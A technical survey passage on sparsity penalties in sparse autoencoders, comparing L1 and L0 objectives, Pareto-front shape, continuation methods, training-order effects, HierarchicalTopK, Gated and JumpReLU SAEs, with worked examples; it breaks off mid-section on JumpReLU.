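Suppose solution A has an L0 of 10 and an error of 10, B has an L0 of 20 and an error of 8, and C has an L0 of 40 and an error of 1. Neither A nor C dominates B, since A has a larger error and C has a larger L0. But error + λL0 is smaller for B than for A only when λ is below 0.2, and smaller for B than for C only when λ is above 0.35, so no λ selects B. As λ falls past 0.3, the minimum moves directly from A to C. On a plot of error against L0, the line from A to C has an error of 7 at L0 = 20, so B lies above it, in a non-convex part of the front.

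A limit on L0 does find B, because B has the smallest error of all the SAEs with an L0 of at most 20. A limit can find any point on any front this way, because if nothing dominates an SAE with an L0 of k, then no SAE with an L0 of k or less has a smaller error. Optimisation researchers call this the ε-constraint method. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs use a version of it, because they fix the number of active latents instead of penalising it.

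The front has no dents if both objectives are convex functions of the same parameters, because averaging two solutions then gives a third that lies on or below the line between them. A lasso sweep therefore reaches the whole front between error and L1. Without convexity, a sweep isn't guaranteed to do this. *Multiobjective Optimization of Non-Smooth PDE-Constrained Problems* (2023) concludes that treating the two objectives separately may yield regularised solutions that a penalty cannot.

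The proof applies only to global minima. An SAE training run may stop at a local minimum, which can lie inside the hull, so a real sweep could find a point like B by chance.

### When L1 selects the wrong variables

A lasso sweep reaches every best compromise between error and L1, but these may not include the best compromises between error and L0. A regression with three predictors shows this. Let x1, x2 and e be orthogonal unit vectors. The predictors are x1, x2 and a blend, x3 = (2x1 + 2x2 + e)/3, which also has length 1. The response is y = 2x1 + 3x2, without noise. The only pair of predictors that fits it perfectly is x1 and x2.

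The lasso does not select exactly this pair at any λ above zero. Take any solution with positive coefficients on x1 and x2 and none on x3. Lower both coefficients by a small amount t, and give x3 a coefficient of 1.5t. The new term contributes tx1 + tx2 + 0.5te, so the fit along x1 and x2 stays the same and an error of 0.5t appears along e. The squared error rises by 0.25t², while the L1 falls by 0.5t. Whenever t is smaller than 2λ, the saving in the penalty is larger than the rise in the error, so the solution we started from was not the minimum. (Negative coefficients on the pair would make both the error and the penalty worse.)

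The whole path, in the notation of the lasso path above, has kinks at the first three values of λ in this table:

| λ | Coefficients of x1, x2, x3 | L1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.67 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 13 |
| 4.67 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 7.33 |
| 1.33 | (0, 1, 2) | 3 | 1.33 |
| 0.4 | (1.4, 2.4, 0.6) | 4.4 | 0.12 |
| 0 | (2, 3, 0) | 5 | 0 |

The blend enters first because it correlates with y more strongly than either true predictor, and it leaves only at λ = 0. The only pair the lasso selects along the path is x2 and x3. Refitting that pair without shrinkage still leaves a squared error of 0.8, while the two true predictors leave none.

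The front between error and L0 is convex in this example. The best single predictor leaves an error of 1.89, so a penalty on the number of nonzero coefficients would select x1 and x2 at any λ between 0 and 1.89. The lasso misses the pair only because it penalises the L1 norm rather than the number of nonzero coefficients.

The general rule is called the irrepresentable condition. It concerns the coefficients that best approximate an irrelevant predictor from the relevant ones. When each coefficient is multiplied by the sign of that relevant predictor's true effect, the sum must not exceed 1 in absolute value. For x3 the sum is 2/3 + 2/3, or 4/3, so the condition fails. According to *Constraints and Conditions* (2016), in data without noise this is almost exactly the condition under which the lasso selects only true variables. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional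 Feature Space* (2009) credits the analysis to Zhao and Yu (2006) and warns that the condition can become restrictive when there are many predictors.

The lasso has the same problem with noisy data. *Stability Selection* (2008) simulates a case much like the example above, with 200 observations of 200 predictors. The first two predictors have a true coefficient of 1, and the third is irrelevant but equally correlated with both of them. When this correlation exceeds 0.5, the lasso always includes the third predictor too. A randomised version, which randomly varies the penalty on each predictor over many runs, still chose the two true predictors almost every time and the third much less often.

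In an SAE, x3 corresponds to a decoder direction that blends two features. All the coefficients in the example are positive, so the calculation applies unchanged to latent activations. If the dictionary contains such a blend alongside the two pure directions, the optimal L1 code for an input with both features uses the blend at every λ, and changing λ only changes the amount.

### The case for the lasso in noisy data

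An L0 limit is not necessarily better, because with noisy data the sparsest good fit may predict badly. Best subset selection is the regression method that finds, for a given k, the k predictors with the smallest squared error. Statisticians long thought it infeasible with more than 30 or 40 predictors. In 2016 Bertsimas, King and Mazumder reformulated it for modern integer-programming solvers, which can handle hundreds or even thousands of predictors. In their simulations, best subset selection consistently predicted better than the lasso.

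Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, repeated the comparison over a wider range of noise levels. The results depended mostly on the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the predictable part of the response divided by the variance of the noise. At a ratio of 1, even a perfect model explains only half the variance in the response. The lasso generally predicted better when the ratio was low, and best subset selection when it was high. Bertsimas and colleagues had used ratios from about 2 to 10, but Hastie and colleagues regard ratios above 2 as rare in many practical applications.

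The lasso does well on noisy data because it shrinks coefficients, which also causes its other problems. Suppose two orthonormal predictors have least-squares coefficients of 1.01 and 1.00. Best subset selection with k = 1 returns (1.01, 0). If a little noise swaps the two values, it selects the other predictor and returns (0, 1.01). At λ = 1, the lasso's answer changes only from (0.51, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.51). Hastie and colleagues describe this using degrees of freedom, which measure how strongly a method's fitted values follow the noise in the response. The lasso's degrees of freedom equal the expected number of predictors it selects, while best subset selection can have far more than k because its search over subsets also adapts to the noise.

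The relaxed lasso performed best overall in their simulations. It takes the predictors that the lasso selected and mixes the lasso's coefficients with unshrunk least-squares coefficients for the same predictors, in a proportion that the user tunes. It did about as well as the lasso with strong noise and about as well as best subset selection with weak noise. This suggests that the lasso's main handicap with weak noise in those simulations was shrinkage rather than its choice of variables.

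This defence of the lasso is probably weaker for SAEs than for regression. An activation is an exact list of numbers with no measurement noise, and the SAE tries to reconstruct that same list. The nearest thing to noise is the part of the activation that no sparse combination of features can express. If an SAE explains 80% of the variance and the rest counts as noise, the signal-to-noise ratio is 4, which is in the range where Bertsimas and colleagues found that best subset selection beat the lasso. The comparison is rough, because the unexplained part is not random as measurement error is. Researchers also mostly want an SAE to find the right features, and good prediction is only a means to that.

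### Following the front directly

If a sweep over λ can miss parts of a front, one remedy is to trace the front directly. Bieker, Gebken and Peitz (2020), in *On the Treatment of Optimization Problems with L1 Penalty Terms*, extended the lasso's homotopy method to nonconvex losses, including those of small neural networks. They treat the loss and the L1 norm of the network's weights as separate objectives.

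The method is based on optimality conditions like the lasso's. The partial derivatives of the loss must have the same absolute value for all nonzero weights, each with the opposite sign to its weight, and must not exceed that value in size for any weight at zero. In the lasso, that value is λ. Points that satisfy these conditions are called Pareto critical, and they include every point on the front, even those in a dent. But in a dent, the weighted sum has a maximum along the front rather than a minimum, so gradient descent on the weighted sum moves away from the point, while a method that looks only for points satisfying the conditions can stay there.

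The algorithm alternates between predicting the next point and correcting the prediction:

1. Start with all weights at zero, where the L1 norm is smallest. The weight with the largest gradient enters first.
2. As long as the same weights are nonzero, the critical points form a smooth curve. Its direction is H⁻¹s, where H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the nonzero weights and s is the list of their signs. Take a step of fixed length in this direction, or a shorter one if a weight would otherwise change sign.
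3. The step leaves the curve slightly, so find the nearest point that satisfies the conditions with the same zeros and signs.
4. When the gradient of a zero weight grows to the common value, the curve may have a kink. Compute a direction for each combination of weights that could enter, discard those that violate the conditions, and follow what is left, which is often a single new direction. A weight that reaches zero drops out.
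5. When no direction is left, this piece of the curve has ended. Look for a starting point on another piece with the ε-constraint method.
6. At the end, throw away the points that others dominate.

For the lasso, H is constant and the curve consists of straight segments, so the prediction needs no correction and the procedure reduces to the homotopy method.

One of their test functions has the loss (x1 − ¼)² + (x2 − ½)² + (x3 − 1)⁴ − ½(x3 − ¼)³. If we minimise the weighted sum exactly, x3 jumps from 0.34 to 1.91 as λ falls past 1.14, and x1 and x2 are zero on both sides of the jump. The continuation method connects these two solutions with a curve along which x1 and x2 each become nonzero and then return to zero.

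Bieker and colleagues also show that a sweep can work poorly when the front has no dents. They tried to recover the three equations of the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic system, from 10,000 noisy data points, with 20 candidate terms per equation. Long stretches of the front were almost parallel to one of the axes, so a small change in λ moved the solution a long way. The solution at the knee of the front, a popular choice, was much less accurate on unseen data than another solution on it.

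### The Iris and MNIST networks

The first neural network Bieker and colleagues tested classifies irises into three species from four measurements. It has two hidden layers of two neurons each and 25 weights, counting biases. The continuation method found three separate pieces of curve, and large parts of the resulting front were non-convex. For comparison, they also trained the network with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, for 5,000 epochs from random starting weights and with various values of λ.

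The Adam solutions fell into two clusters. With a large λ, training always drove the weights towards zero. With a small λ, or none, it ended close to the front, but with a larger L1 norm than continuation solutions of comparable training error. At λ = 0.001, the starting weights determined which cluster a run ended in, and no run at any λ produced a solution of intermediate sparsity. Both methods reached low training errors, but the sparser continuation solutions had significantly lower test errors, which the paper plots but does not list.

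The dents in the front may not fully explain the clusters. When all the connection weights in such a network are zero, changing any one of them doesn't affect the output, because each hidden neuron outputs zero and the later weights would block any change. The loss therefore has zero gradient in these weights, while the L1 penalty rises as any of them moves away from zero. This makes zero a local minimum for the connection weights at every λ above zero, however good other solutions are. Bieker and colleagues also suspect that a local optimum causes the collapse at large λ. Adam thus misses intermediate solutions partly because it fails to find global minima, and the convex-hull theorem does not cover such failures.

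The second network distinguishes handwritten 3s from 6s in MNIST images reduced to 6 × 6 pixels. It has two hidden layers of four neurons and 173 parameters. Even at this size, Bieker and colleagues had to approximate the second derivatives and, when the curve split into several branches, follow only the first suitable one. Adam, with 500 epochs per run, again produced two clusters and much less sparse networks.

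This time, the continuation method also missed some solutions that Adam found, which had a slightly lower error than any of its own points. These suggest that the front has another, much less sparse part, which the method would have needed more starting points to reach. Training and test error were almost the same, and test error did not rise again at the dense end, so sparsity did not protect this network from overfitting. *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) states that continuation can generally reach non-convex parts of a front, but that a finite number of starts does not guarantee reaching all of them.

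### Scaling up to millions of weights

The matrix H has a row and a column for each nonzero weight, so the method soon needs too much computation. Amakor, Sonntag and Peitz (2023), in *A multiobjective continuation method to compute the regularization path*, replaced the heavy computations with lighter ones. To predict the next point when moving towards a denser network, their method takes a few gradient steps on the loss. When moving towards a sparser one, it shifts every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. It then corrects the prediction by repeatedly making small changes that improve both the loss and the L1 norm, until no such change can be found. It chooses each change to make the smaller of the two improvements as large as possible. The final version appeared in *Machine Learning with Applications* in 2025, but the numbers below come from the preprint.

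On MNIST, with all ten digits and 16,330 parameters, finding a first point in the middle of the front took 500 iterations. Each of the 43 further points took 7 iterations to predict and 20 to correct. The comparison sweep used 44 separate Adam runs of 200 iterations each, about five times as many iterations in total. A second experiment made the same comparison with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, using 20 points for each method.

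| Dataset | Parameters | Method | Time (seconds) | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16,330 | Sweep | 1,140 | 98.83% | 94.94% |
| MNIST | 16,330 | Continuation | 329 | 97.92% | 95.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,742,546 | Sweep | 575 | 60.95% | 41.63% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,742,546 | Continuation | 1,193 | 54.45% | 52.80% |

Continuation had lower training accuracy and higher test accuracy on both datasets, by less than a percentage point on MNIST and by 11 points on CIFAR-10. It was more than three times as fast on MNIST but took twice as long on CIFAR-10. The sweep points again clustered at the two ends of the front, while the continuation points were spread along it. The densest networks overfitted, so Amakor and colleagues suggest starting with a sparse network and stopping when reducing the loss further would sacrifice too much sparsity.

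These numbers show that the method runs on large networks, but they do not show that non-convex parts of the front caused the sweep to fail. The choice of weights may explain some of the clustering. Amakor and colleagues gave the two objectives weights that add up to 1 and spaced them evenly. With 44 such pairs, half the runs have a λ between ⅓ and 3, and none has a λ between 0 and 0.024. Evenly spaced weights do not in general give evenly spaced solutions, as *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* also points out. A sweep that raised λ by a constant factor at each step might have filled some of the gap.

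The methods also differed in ways unrelated to the shape of the front. Continuation started each network from the previous one, and the starting point can change the result. Its corrector set weights exactly to zero, which ordinary Adam steps rarely do. Continuation was also not certain to find the whole front, because the convergence theorem that Amakor and colleagues cite assumes convex objectives, and a neural network's loss is not convex. On the Iris data, with a 55-parameter network, they too found three disconnected pieces, but only by restarting from many random points with very small steps, which took close to a day. A fairer test would use the same optimiser, the same starting points and a well-spaced λ, and change only whether the method penalises the L1 norm or limits it.

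### What carries over to sparse autoencoders

No published study appears to have applied a continuation method to an SAE. The closest is Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's controller, which makes a chosen L0 easier to reach but does not follow a curve of solutions.

The network studies also penalise weights, whereas an SAE's sparsity penalty applies to its latent activations. A sparse network in those studies has few nonzero weights, and the same ones are nonzero for every input. An SAE can have no zero weights and still activate only 50 latents on each token, a different 50 each time. Its path has a kink wherever a latent switches on or off for a particular input, and there may be billions of inputs, so an algorithm that stops at every kink would make little progress along the path. Interchangeable hidden neurons made the curves split even in the small networks, and an SAE has thousands of interchangeable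 latents.

The non-convex regions in an SAE's trade-off curve between L0 and error may also be smaller because both quantities are averaged over many inputs. The argument below is inferred from a general theorem and has not been established for trained SAEs.

Suppose the dictionary is fixed and an exact solver chooses the code for each input separately. Let every input have the three options from the first example: 10 active latents with an error of 10, 20 with an error of 8, or 40 with an error of 1. If the solver uses 10 latents on two thirds of the inputs and 40 on the rest, the average L0 is 20 and the average error is 7. Using 20 latents on every input gives the same average L0 with an error of 8, so that solution, which no λ could reach, is no longer on the front.

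The Shapley–Folkman theorem makes this general. Each possible code for an input gives a point with two coordinates, L0 and error. The theorem implies that we can produce any point in the convex hull of the possible averages by using real codes for all but at most two inputs, and averages of codes for those two. When there are many inputs, replacing those averages with real codes barely changes the result. With a million inputs and at most 1,000 active latents on each, the average L0 moves by at most 0.002. The attainable set is therefore almost convex, and any dents in its boundary are very small.

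A sweep can find the solutions in between if the inputs differ. If all inputs were identical, they would all switch from 10 latents to 40 at λ = 0.3, and the average L0 would jump. Real inputs differ, so each switches at its own λ and the average changes gradually. A limit allows the better mixture of 10 and 40 latents only if it applies to the average, as BatchTopK's limit on the total over many inputs does. A TopK limit of 20 on every input would give an error of 8.

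Averaging over many inputs does not remove the difference between L1 and L0. The optimal L1 code for every input that contains x1 and x2 includes some of the blend x3, regardless of the other inputs.

A large dent in the front would have to come from what the inputs share, the dictionary and the encoder. One dictionary might be excellent at an L0 of 10 and a very different one at 40, while both are poor at 20. Averaging the two would not help, but an SAE of twice the width could contain both and use one on some inputs and the other on the rest. With exact codes, and ignoring differences in the decoder bias, a dent can therefore be no deeper than the improvement from doubling the width at the same L0. If doubling the width lowers the error by 5%, no solution on the front at the original width can lie more than about 5% above the hull.

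No such bound applies to the encoder. In the example, it would have to separate, in a single pass, the inputs that should get 10 latents from those that should get 40, and its linear thresholds may be unable to do so. If they cannot, a real SAE's attainable set is smaller than an exact solver's, and its boundary could curve inward where the solver's does not.

In a sweep, a deep dent should make the L0 jump when λ changes only slightly, as the L1 norm did in the Iris network. The published SAE sweeps don't show this. Cunningham and colleagues obtained a smooth curve, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could train L1 SAEs at L0 targets from 15 to 45, which would have been difficult if the L0 had jumped over that range. This is only mild evidence against large dents, because the second result comes from synthetic data, and because training that settles in local minima can produce intermediate L0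 values even where the best solutions jump.

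## How the order of training along the path changes the result

Researchers often use a warm start, which means they begin training at one value of λ from the solution they found at another. For the lasso, a warm start only saves time. In a non-convex problem, the order of the λ values can also change the solutions, because training tends to end in a minimum near its starting point.

### Two solutions at the same λ

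A model with two weights is enough to show this. Let its output be the product uv, let the correct output be 1, and penalise both weights:

(1 − uv)² + λ(|u| + |v|)

Setting both weights to zero gives a local minimum at every λ above zero, because raising both to a small value t lowers the squared error by only about 2t² but increases the penalty by 2λt. If λ is below about 0.77, there is a second local minimum where the weights are equal and positive. The table compares two sequences of warm starts, one beginning at λ = 0 with both weights at 1 and the other beginning at a high λ with both at zero.

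| λ | Weights, λ rising | Loss | Weights, λ falling | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.39 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.93 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.71, 0.71 | 1.24 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |

When λ increases during training, the weights stay positive until the minimum at positive weights disappears, even though zero has the lower loss from λ = 0.54 onwards. When λ decreases, the weights stay at zero throughout. Neither order gives the lower loss at every λ.

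An SAE can get stuck in a similar way. If a ReLU latent is inactive on every input, small changes to its weights leave it inactive, so neither the reconstruction error nor the penalty gives it a gradient. A run that starts with a very high λ can make latents inactive, and they then stay inactive after λ falls. For this reason Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, like many others, add a separate loss that revives dead latents.

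### From sparse to dense, or from dense to sparse

The lasso is usually fitted by starting at a high λ and lowering it by a constant factor at each step. Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, say this is because sparse models are easier to optimise and are often the ones people want. For their own neural network, however, they found that starting low and raising λ was far more effective.

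LassoNet, their method, selects which input variables a network may use. The prediction is θᵀx + g(x), where θᵀx is an ordinary linear model and g is a neural network. The method minimises the prediction loss plus λ‖θ‖₁, subject to the constraint

|W_jk| ≤ M|θ_j|

for every variable j and every unit k in the first hidden layer, where W_jk is the weight from the variable to the unit. If the penalty pushes θ_j to zero, all of the variable's weights into the network must be zero too. M sets how much the network may add to the linear part. At M = 0 the method is the lasso, and as M grows without limit it becomes an ordinary network without a penalty.

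Training goes from dense to sparse:

1. Train the network on the prediction loss alone, with all variables available.
2. Raise λ by a constant factor.
3. Continue from the current weights for a fixed number of epochs. After each gradient step, apply an operation that shrinks θ and the first-layer weights together so that they satisfy the constraint.
4. Repeat from step 2 until no variables remain.

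Lemhadri and colleagues report that training the whole path takes about as much computation as training a single model. They also found that models trained from dense to sparse had lower test errors than models trained from sparse to dense. Their explanation is that sparse-to-dense training gets caught in local minima that generalise poorly, while a dense network already generalises well and largely continues to do so as variables are removed.

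The evidence for this is one plot, and test error doesn't measure whether the method selects the right variables. A second example tests selection by adding 13 variables of pure noise to the 13 real ones in a dataset of Boston house prices. On the dense-to-sparse path, the model with the lowest test error used 13 variables, of which 12 were real. However, noise unrelated to everything else is fairly easy to exclude, and this example does not compare the two orders.

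The danger of local minima should carry over to SAEs. The advantage in test error may not matter much, because SAEs are seldom short of training data.

### When starting sparse works

Starting sparse can also work well in a non-convex problem. *Short-and-Sparse Deconvolution* (Lau, Qu and colleagues, 2019) studies signals in which one short pattern, the kernel, recurs at a few unknown times with unknown strengths. An example is the pulse of fluorescence that follows each firing of a neuron. As in an SAE, the loss contains the product of two unknowns, here the kernel and the sparse list of strengths. The loss is a squared error plus an L1 penalty on the strengths, and the kernel's norm is fixed at 1.

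A high λ allows few combinations of times, which makes the loss surface simple but the estimated kernel imprecise. Lowering λ brings the minima closer to the true kernel, but the surface can be very flat around them, and noise can create false minima. Lau and colleagues therefore start with a high λ, multiply it by a factor such as 0.9 at each stage, and begin each stage from the previous solution. In simulations, this beat the same algorithm at a fixed λ and several other methods, both for random kernels and for smooth ones, which are harder to recover because they resemble slightly shifted copies of themselves.

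Starting with a high λ is safer here than in an SAE for two reasons. The initial kernel is a short stretch of the signal, so it is already a sum of a few shifted copies of the true kernel. There is also only one kernel to learn, so a high λ cannot leave others unused.

Convolutional dictionary learning extends the problem to several kernels, and a high starting λ could make some of them duplicates. This follows from the loss and is not an experimental result. Suppose a signal contains pattern A at strength 3 and pattern B at strength 1, never overlapping, and λ starts high enough to zero out any pattern weaker than 2. Only A then affects the kernels, and two of them may learn it. Neither term of the loss penalises this, because two identical kernels can split the strength of 3 in any way, such as 2 and 1, with the same reconstruction and the same L1. When λ falls, a kernel that matches A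 and has no resemblance to B still doesn't respond to B, so no gradient moves it towards B. SAE latents could duplicate each other in the same way.

### Schedules in sparse autoencoders

SAE training mostly goes from dense to sparse within a single run. An early example is *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014), whose networks follow the same rule as the later TopK SAEs.

Makhzani and Frey found that when k was low, such as 15 on MNIST, the network assigned individual hidden units to groups of similar images in the first few epochs. Those units kept being selected and improving, while the others received no gradient and became dead units. To prevent this, they started at k = 100, lowered k linearly to 15 over the first half of training, and kept it there for the second half. They reported that this trains all the units even when the final k is low.

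The resulting units differ from those of the dense network in what they have learned, as well as in how many are active. At k = 100 the units learned very local pieces of digits, and at k = 40 they learned longer strokes. So the schedule keeps units alive at the start, but they still have to change considerably as k falls.

With an L1 penalty, the equivalent is to raise λ gradually, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did before switching on their controller. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) raised λ linearly throughout training for SAEs on the vision model DINOv3. P-annealing instead changes the shape of the penalty during training.

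With such a long ramp, the final λ is a poor guide to the penalty under which the SAE did most of its learning. Beattie and colleagues trained on 100 million image patches in batches of 16,384, or about 6,100 steps. The learning rate rose for 500 steps and then fell to zero along a cosine curve. By the time λ reached 90% of its final value, the learning rate was only about 3% of its peak. An SAE trained at the final λ throughout could well be sparser. They did not compare the schedule with a constant λ, so we cannot tell from their results whether it helped.

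### Descending and ascending to the right L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the order directly, on synthetic data in which they knew the true features. The data had 50 features at right angles to each other in a space of 100 dimensions. The most common feature was present in 34.5% of inputs and the rarest in 5%, with random correlations between them, and the true L0 was 11. They trained BatchTopK SAEs in two ways:

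- One SAE started at an L0 of 20 and the other at 2.
- Both moved linearly to 11 over the first 25,000 steps.
- Both then trained at 11 for another 5,000 steps.

The SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 learned the correct features, while the one whose L0 was raised from 2 still had many incorrect latents at the end. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that, below the true L0, latents that mix correlated features reconstruct better than correct ones, so gradient descent moves towards these mixtures and may then be unable to leave them. In their account, incorrect latents have no comparable advantage above the true L0, so they are less likely to form a local minimum.

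Both SAEs started nine latents away from the target and moved at the same speed, so the comparison is fair in that respect. The experiment doesn't show whether the ascending SAE was stuck or just slow. It trained for 25,000 steps below the true L0 and only 5,000 at it, and a much longer final phase would help to distinguish these possibilities. The data were also simpler than a language model's activations, which probably contain more features than dimensions.

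When the true L0 is unknown, this result is a reason to start too dense rather than too sparse. But a good start cannot make up for a final L0 that is too low. In a smaller example by the same researchers, with five features and a true L0 of 2, an SAE started at the correct solution, but its latents still drifted into mixtures of features when it was trained at an L0 of 1.8.

### Training every sparsity level at once

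None of these comparisons of training order used a language model. Lemhadri and colleagues worked on supervised prediction, Lau and colleagues on simulated signals, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso on toy data. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* uses a language model, but its method, HierarchicalTopK, trains a single SAE for all sparsity levels together, so there is no order to choose.

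Where a TopK SAE computes one reconstruction, HierarchicalTopK computes one from the largest activation alone, one from the two largest, and so on up to a maximum K, and minimises the average of the K squared errors:

(1/K) · (‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂_K‖²)

Here x̂_j is the reconstruction from the j largest activations. For an activation that contains three orthogonal directions at strengths 3, 1 and 0.4, a perfect dictionary leaves squared errors of 1.16, 0.16 and 0 for j = 1, 2 and 3, so the loss at K = 3 is their mean, 0.44. The strongest latent appears in all K reconstructions and the weakest in only one, so the loss favours latents that reduce the error when few others are active.

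The extra reconstructions add little training time, because each is the previous reconstruction plus one latent. With optimised code, a training step took 10.05 milliseconds, compared with 9.92 for an ordinary TopK SAE. Computing the error at only every eighth level worked equally well, but computing it at only every 64th level made reconstruction with fewer than 128 latents clearly worse.

The *Multiple Sparsity Budgets* experiments used SAEs with a width of 65,536, trained on activations from the 12th layer of Gemma-2 2B over a billion tokens of web text. They compared one HierarchicalTopK SAE with K = 128 to separate TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained at 32, 64 and 128 active latents, and to JumpReLU SAEs with various sparsity coefficients. The HierarchicalTopK SAE matched or beat all the others in variance explained at every sparsity level they covered, so a user can train once and choose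 the L0 afterwards, at least up to K. BatchTopK SAEs trained at 128 kept improving when allowed up to 512 latents, possibly because their training lets the number of active latents vary between inputs.

Lowering k in an already trained TopK SAE works less well, perhaps partly because many latents rarely rank among the strongest. As k fell from 128, latents that fired less than once in 100,000 tokens accumulated much faster in the ordinary SAEs than in the HierarchicalTopK SAE.

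On an automated interpretability score based on descriptions of the latents, the HierarchicalTopK SAE scored almost the same with 128 active latents as with 32, while TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained at 128 tended to score lower than those trained at 32. This is evidence that HierarchicalTopK's latents stay easy to describe when more of them are active, but not that they match the model's features. The paper calls for user studies and notes that it tested a single model and dataset.

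There is also a reason to expect some mixing, because the loss always includes levels below the true L0, where mixed latents reconstruct better. For example, suppose two orthogonal features of strength 1 are both present in half the inputs and each is present alone in a quarter, so the true L0 is 1.5. One latent stays on the first feature and the other tilts from the second feature towards the first, with activations set so that the two latents together still reconstruct both features exactly. The tilt lowers the one-latent error when both features are present, but raises the error at every level when the second is alone. Ignoring the decoder bias, the best tilt is about 34° at K = 2 but less than 1° at K = 128, because nearly all the levels are then above the true L0. If the true L0 of a language model's activations were close to K, far more levels would favour mixing. Training HierarchicalTopK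 at several values of K on synthetic data with known features would show how large the effect is.

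## Training objectives that replace or modify the L1 penalty

An L1 penalty makes an SAE underestimate its latent activations at every λ, regardless of the order in which training used the λ values. Since 2024, researchers have proposed many other ways to keep SAEs sparse. Most of these reconstruct the model's activations better at the same L0, but there is less evidence that they also make latents easier to interpret, and that evidence is more mixed.

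### Where shrinkage comes from

Take an SAE with a single latent, whose decoder direction has length 1, and an input that contains this direction at strength 1. If the latent's activation is f, the loss is

(1 − f)² + λf

The slope of this loss is −2(1 − f) + λ, which is zero at f = 1 − λ/2. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the example of λ = 1, where the SAE reconstructs 1 as ½. An activation of 1 would be just as sparse and would reconstruct the input perfectly, but its L1 penalty would be higher.

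An L0 penalty instead adds the same amount λ for every active latent, however large the activation. If the input contains the direction at strength c, keeping the latent at f = c leaves no reconstruction error and adds λ to the loss, while switching it off adds c². The best code therefore keeps the latent at f = c if c is greater than √λ and switches it off otherwise. The table shows the effect of both penalties, at λ = 0.5, on an input that contains three orthogonal directions.

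| Strength in the input | Activation with L1 | Activation with L0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.75 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 0 |

The L0 code is sparser and more accurate than the L1 code, using two latents instead of three and leaving a squared error of 0.16 instead of 0.19.

Comparing the lengths of activations and reconstructions would be a poor way to measure shrinkage in a trained SAE, because a reconstruction that misses part of the activation is shorter even without any shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead find the number γ such that dividing every reconstruction by γ gives the lowest squared error. With E for the average over inputs, this is

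γ = E[‖x̂‖²] / E[x̂ · x]

γ is 1 when there is no shrinkage, and ½ in the one-latent example at λ = 1. In L1 SAEs trained on a one-layer language model, γ was below 1 and fell further as λ rose.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether correcting shrinkage is enough to fix an L1 SAE. They froze a trained L1 SAE and learned a new scale and offset for each latent's activation. This removed the shrinkage but improved reconstruction only slightly, and the rescaled SAEs remained well behind Gated SAEs, which the same paper introduced. Most of the advantage of Gated SAEs therefore seems to come from better encoder and decoder directions. The L1 penalty had made the directions worse too, which fits the regression example in which the lasso used a blend of two predictors in place of the right pair.

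### Gated SAEs

The encoder of an ordinary SAE both decides which latents are active and estimates how active they are. Only the first task needs a sparsity penalty, so a Gated SAE separates the two:

π(x) = W_gate (x − b_dec) + b_gate

f(x) = 1[π(x) > 0] ⊙ ReLU(W_mag (x − b_dec) + b_mag)

The gate, 1[π(x) > 0], is 1 for latents with a positive π and 0 for the rest. The symbol ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, so the gate switches latents on and off and the second factor sets their size. To save parameters, W_mag uses the same encoder directions as W_gate and differs only by a learned scale for each latent.

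The gate jumps between 0 and 1, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot train it directly. The loss gets around this with two extra terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ReLU(π(x))‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(π(x)))‖²

The L1 penalty applies to the positive part of π. The last term measures how well a frozen copy of the decoder reconstructs the input when these same values are used as latent activations. This trains the gate to respond when a direction is present. Because the copy is frozen, the shrunken values do not influence the dictionary.

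In the one-latent example, the second and third terms add up to the old L1 loss, so π settles at ½ when λ = 1. Because π is positive, the latent is on. The L1 penalty does not affect the magnitude part, which learns the correct activation of 1.

Reconstruction became worse when Rajamanoharan and colleagues unfroze the decoder and let the last term train it as well. Giving the two parts of the encoder completely separate weights slightly reduced performance.

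A training step for a Gated SAE takes 50% more computation than for an ordinary SAE, so the main experiments compared Gated SAEs with L1 SAEs that had 50% more latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained both at several values of λ on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. The Gated SAEs recovered more of the language model's loss at a given L0 at every site, and at many sites they needed half as many active latents to recover the same amount. Some of this gap might be easy to close, because L1 SAEs tend to have many very weak activations that raise L0 and add little to the reconstruction, and the comparison did not prune them.

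The same paper includes a human study. Raters judged whether 342 latents were interpretable, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no" without knowing which type of SAE each latent came from. With these answers scored as 2, 1 and 0, the Gated latents averaged 0.13 higher (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26, p = 0.06). This is good evidence that the better reconstruction did not make the latents less interpretable, but it does not establish whether they became more interpretable.

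### JumpReLU and its gradient

Because the two parts share their directions, a Gated SAE is equivalent to one encoder layer followed by a function called JumpReLU, with a threshold θ for each latent:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

Here z is the latent's pre-activation, the encoder's output before this function. The jump helps when features interfere. Suppose other features often raise a latent's pre-activation to as much as 0.5 when its own feature is absent. A ReLU latent can stay off in these cases only if its bias subtracts 0.5, which also lowers a correct value of 2 to 1.5. A JumpReLU latent with θ = 0.5 stays off in these cases and still outputs 2 when its feature is present.

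Later in 2024, Rajamanoharan and several of the same colleagues introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which learn the thresholds directly and replace the L1 penalty with L0:

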